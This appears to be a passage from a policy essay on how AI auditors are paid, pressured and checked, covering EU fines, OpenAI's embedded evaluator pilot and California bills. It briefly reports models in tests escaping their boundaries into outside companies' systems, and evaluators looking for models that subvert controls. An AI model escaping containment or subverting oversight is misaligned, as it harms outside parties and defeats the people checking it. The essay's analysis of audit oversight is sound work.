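The code sets no penalty for the evaluator, but the European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its obligations under the Act. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, so even a 1% chance of paying it has an expected cost of €6 million. That could be enough to make the developer want a good audit, although the fine applies only to breaches of the law and not to faults that a careful developer missed. The Commission can also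 evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, which is the strongest re-checking power in the table. If it used that power on models that evaluators had recently passed, it would learn which evaluators to trust.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is not backed by a comparable threat. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge to strengthen their internal controls and bring in outside auditors. After a meeting in early December, the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House statement. The companies could therefore hire auditors a month before they have the standards the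 auditors are supposed to check.

### The terms evaluators work under

According to ITPro, OpenAI treats its embedded assessors as partly fulfilling the accord. The programme is therefore an early indication of what a company will accept as an outside audit when it writes the terms.

The assessors' access can include unfinished models, source code, training data and the researchers responsible. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

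OpenAI decides much of what its auditors see. It chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It must approve in advance the models, documents and researchers available to Transluce, and METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed, as Mother Jones reports. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which probably discourages employees from reporting anything embarrassing.

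Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI later fired, called that an overpromise the company wanted to retract quietly. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts both points. He praises OpenAI for its choice of evaluators and for inviting them voluntarily, but concludes that it hasn't kept Altman's promise.

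When contracts are short, developers can reward auditors with further access. Apollo's four-month contract ends in the spring of 2027, and OpenAI will then have to decide whether to invite it back, probably soon after reading its findings. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep developers willing to work with them. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from evaluators who worry about whether developers will let them back in.

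In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose several protections against this pressure. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers, and people would have to wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. The paper also recommends exploring ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

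OpenAI has adopted some of this, with rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. It hasn't adopted standard terms, since each assessor negotiated a different deal. Apollo won the right to explain publicly what conditions and limits it worked under. This makes restrictions more embarrassing for OpenAI and lets readers trust a clean report less if the assessment was restricted, but it doesn't reward Apollo for searching harder.

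More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and for developers to give several groups of evaluators the same access as their own safety staff. Several groups would be harder to pressure than one, because a developer that dropped a critical evaluator would still face the others.

The remaining difficulty is how evaluators are funded. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays assessors in cash or subsidised computing, regardless of whether the results are favourable. Their financial incentives are therefore a flat fee and the hope of another contract. Evaluators who refuse fees may still need help. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator that turned the credits down would have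 had to raise the money elsewhere or read far less of the evidence.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators so that developers no longer select them. Caroline Siegel-Singh, who works there, wants companies and governments to pool the money, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. The clearinghouse would still have to find out which evaluators did good work.

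### When a test escapes

Evaluators can also cause harm themselves. In 2026, models that the security firm Irregular was testing for hacking ability got into the systems of outside companies. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its external testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. It blamed the combination of the test setup and the models' increased capabilities. Evaluators sometimes switch off safeguards in such tests to measure what a model could do without them.

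Letting a model escape during an audit is in some ways the opposite of missing a fault, because the escape itself demonstrates a dangerous ability. It also harms people who never agreed to take part in the test. SB 813 addresses this error fairly directly by making cybersecurity lapses grounds for suspending an independent verification organization (IVO).

If the law punishes escapes more reliably than misses, however, evaluators will concentrate on preventing escapes. Suppose either error carries a $10 million penalty, and an evaluator can spend $1 million on better containment or a deeper search. Better containment would cut the chance of an escape from 6% to 1%, and somebody would almost certainly notice an escape, so the evaluator would save about $500,000 in expected penalties. A deeper search would cut the chance of missing a fault from 70% to 40%, but if only one miss in a hundred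 is discovered, it would save just $30,000. The evaluator would choose containment, or avoid risky tests altogether. Containment is worth paying for, but a government that also wants thorough searches needs to discover misses more often. It should also reduce penalties for evaluators who report an escape promptly, because otherwise they have a reason to hide it.

### How close the rules come to a vigilant incentive

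No AI audit rule with public terms takes away an auditor's pay when someone discovers that the auditor missed a problem. Under most of these rules, the developer pays the auditor, who is more likely to get further work if the developer is satisfied.

The threat of losing a licence, as in California's November proposals, comes closest to rewarding vigilance. An auditor would keep its income when companies behave well but could lose it after missing a fault. With compulsory audits, a licence would be worth much more than an IVO designation is under SB 813. But the threat works only if somebody checks for missed faults, and the proposals as reported contain no back-checks or planted faults. Unredacted findings would help officials compare auditors, but the comparison wouldn't reveal a fault that both auditors missed.

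California could get some of this without a new law. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their files for ten years, so inspectors could select and examine old audits, as the PCAOB does with financial audits. The criteria for IVOs could include a test with planted faults, since the agency already has to judge applicants' competence.

### The case for starting with registration

Supporters of a gradual approach argue that governments don't yet know what to require. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late leaves society exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to avoid both problems, because developers disclose how they manage risk, government bodies check their claims, and lawmakers can use the evidence to write better rules later.

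The state of the science supports some patience. It remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). A law that required today's tests could keep auditors running them long after they had stopped being suitable for newer models. The Center also warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

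Auditors are also in short supply. If every large developer needed an audit next month, many would have to hire firms with little relevant experience, and those firms would soon have an interest in keeping standards low. A register at least shows who is in the market and excludes the most obvious conflicts of interest before demand rises. Voluntary audits let good evaluators develop their methods with developers who want to hear about faults.

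These are good reasons to delay a detailed mandate, but weaker reasons to delay checking the auditors. Voluntary audits will mostly come from developers who expect to do well, so they produce little evidence about other developers. And lawmakers can't learn which auditors find faults from a register that collects no audit results, however long they wait.

Bauer-Kahan's office justified AB 1405 by comparing AI audits with financial ones, according to the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because the United States began requiring audited accounts from listed companies in the 1930s but left auditors largely to review themselves until Congress created the PCAOB in 2002.
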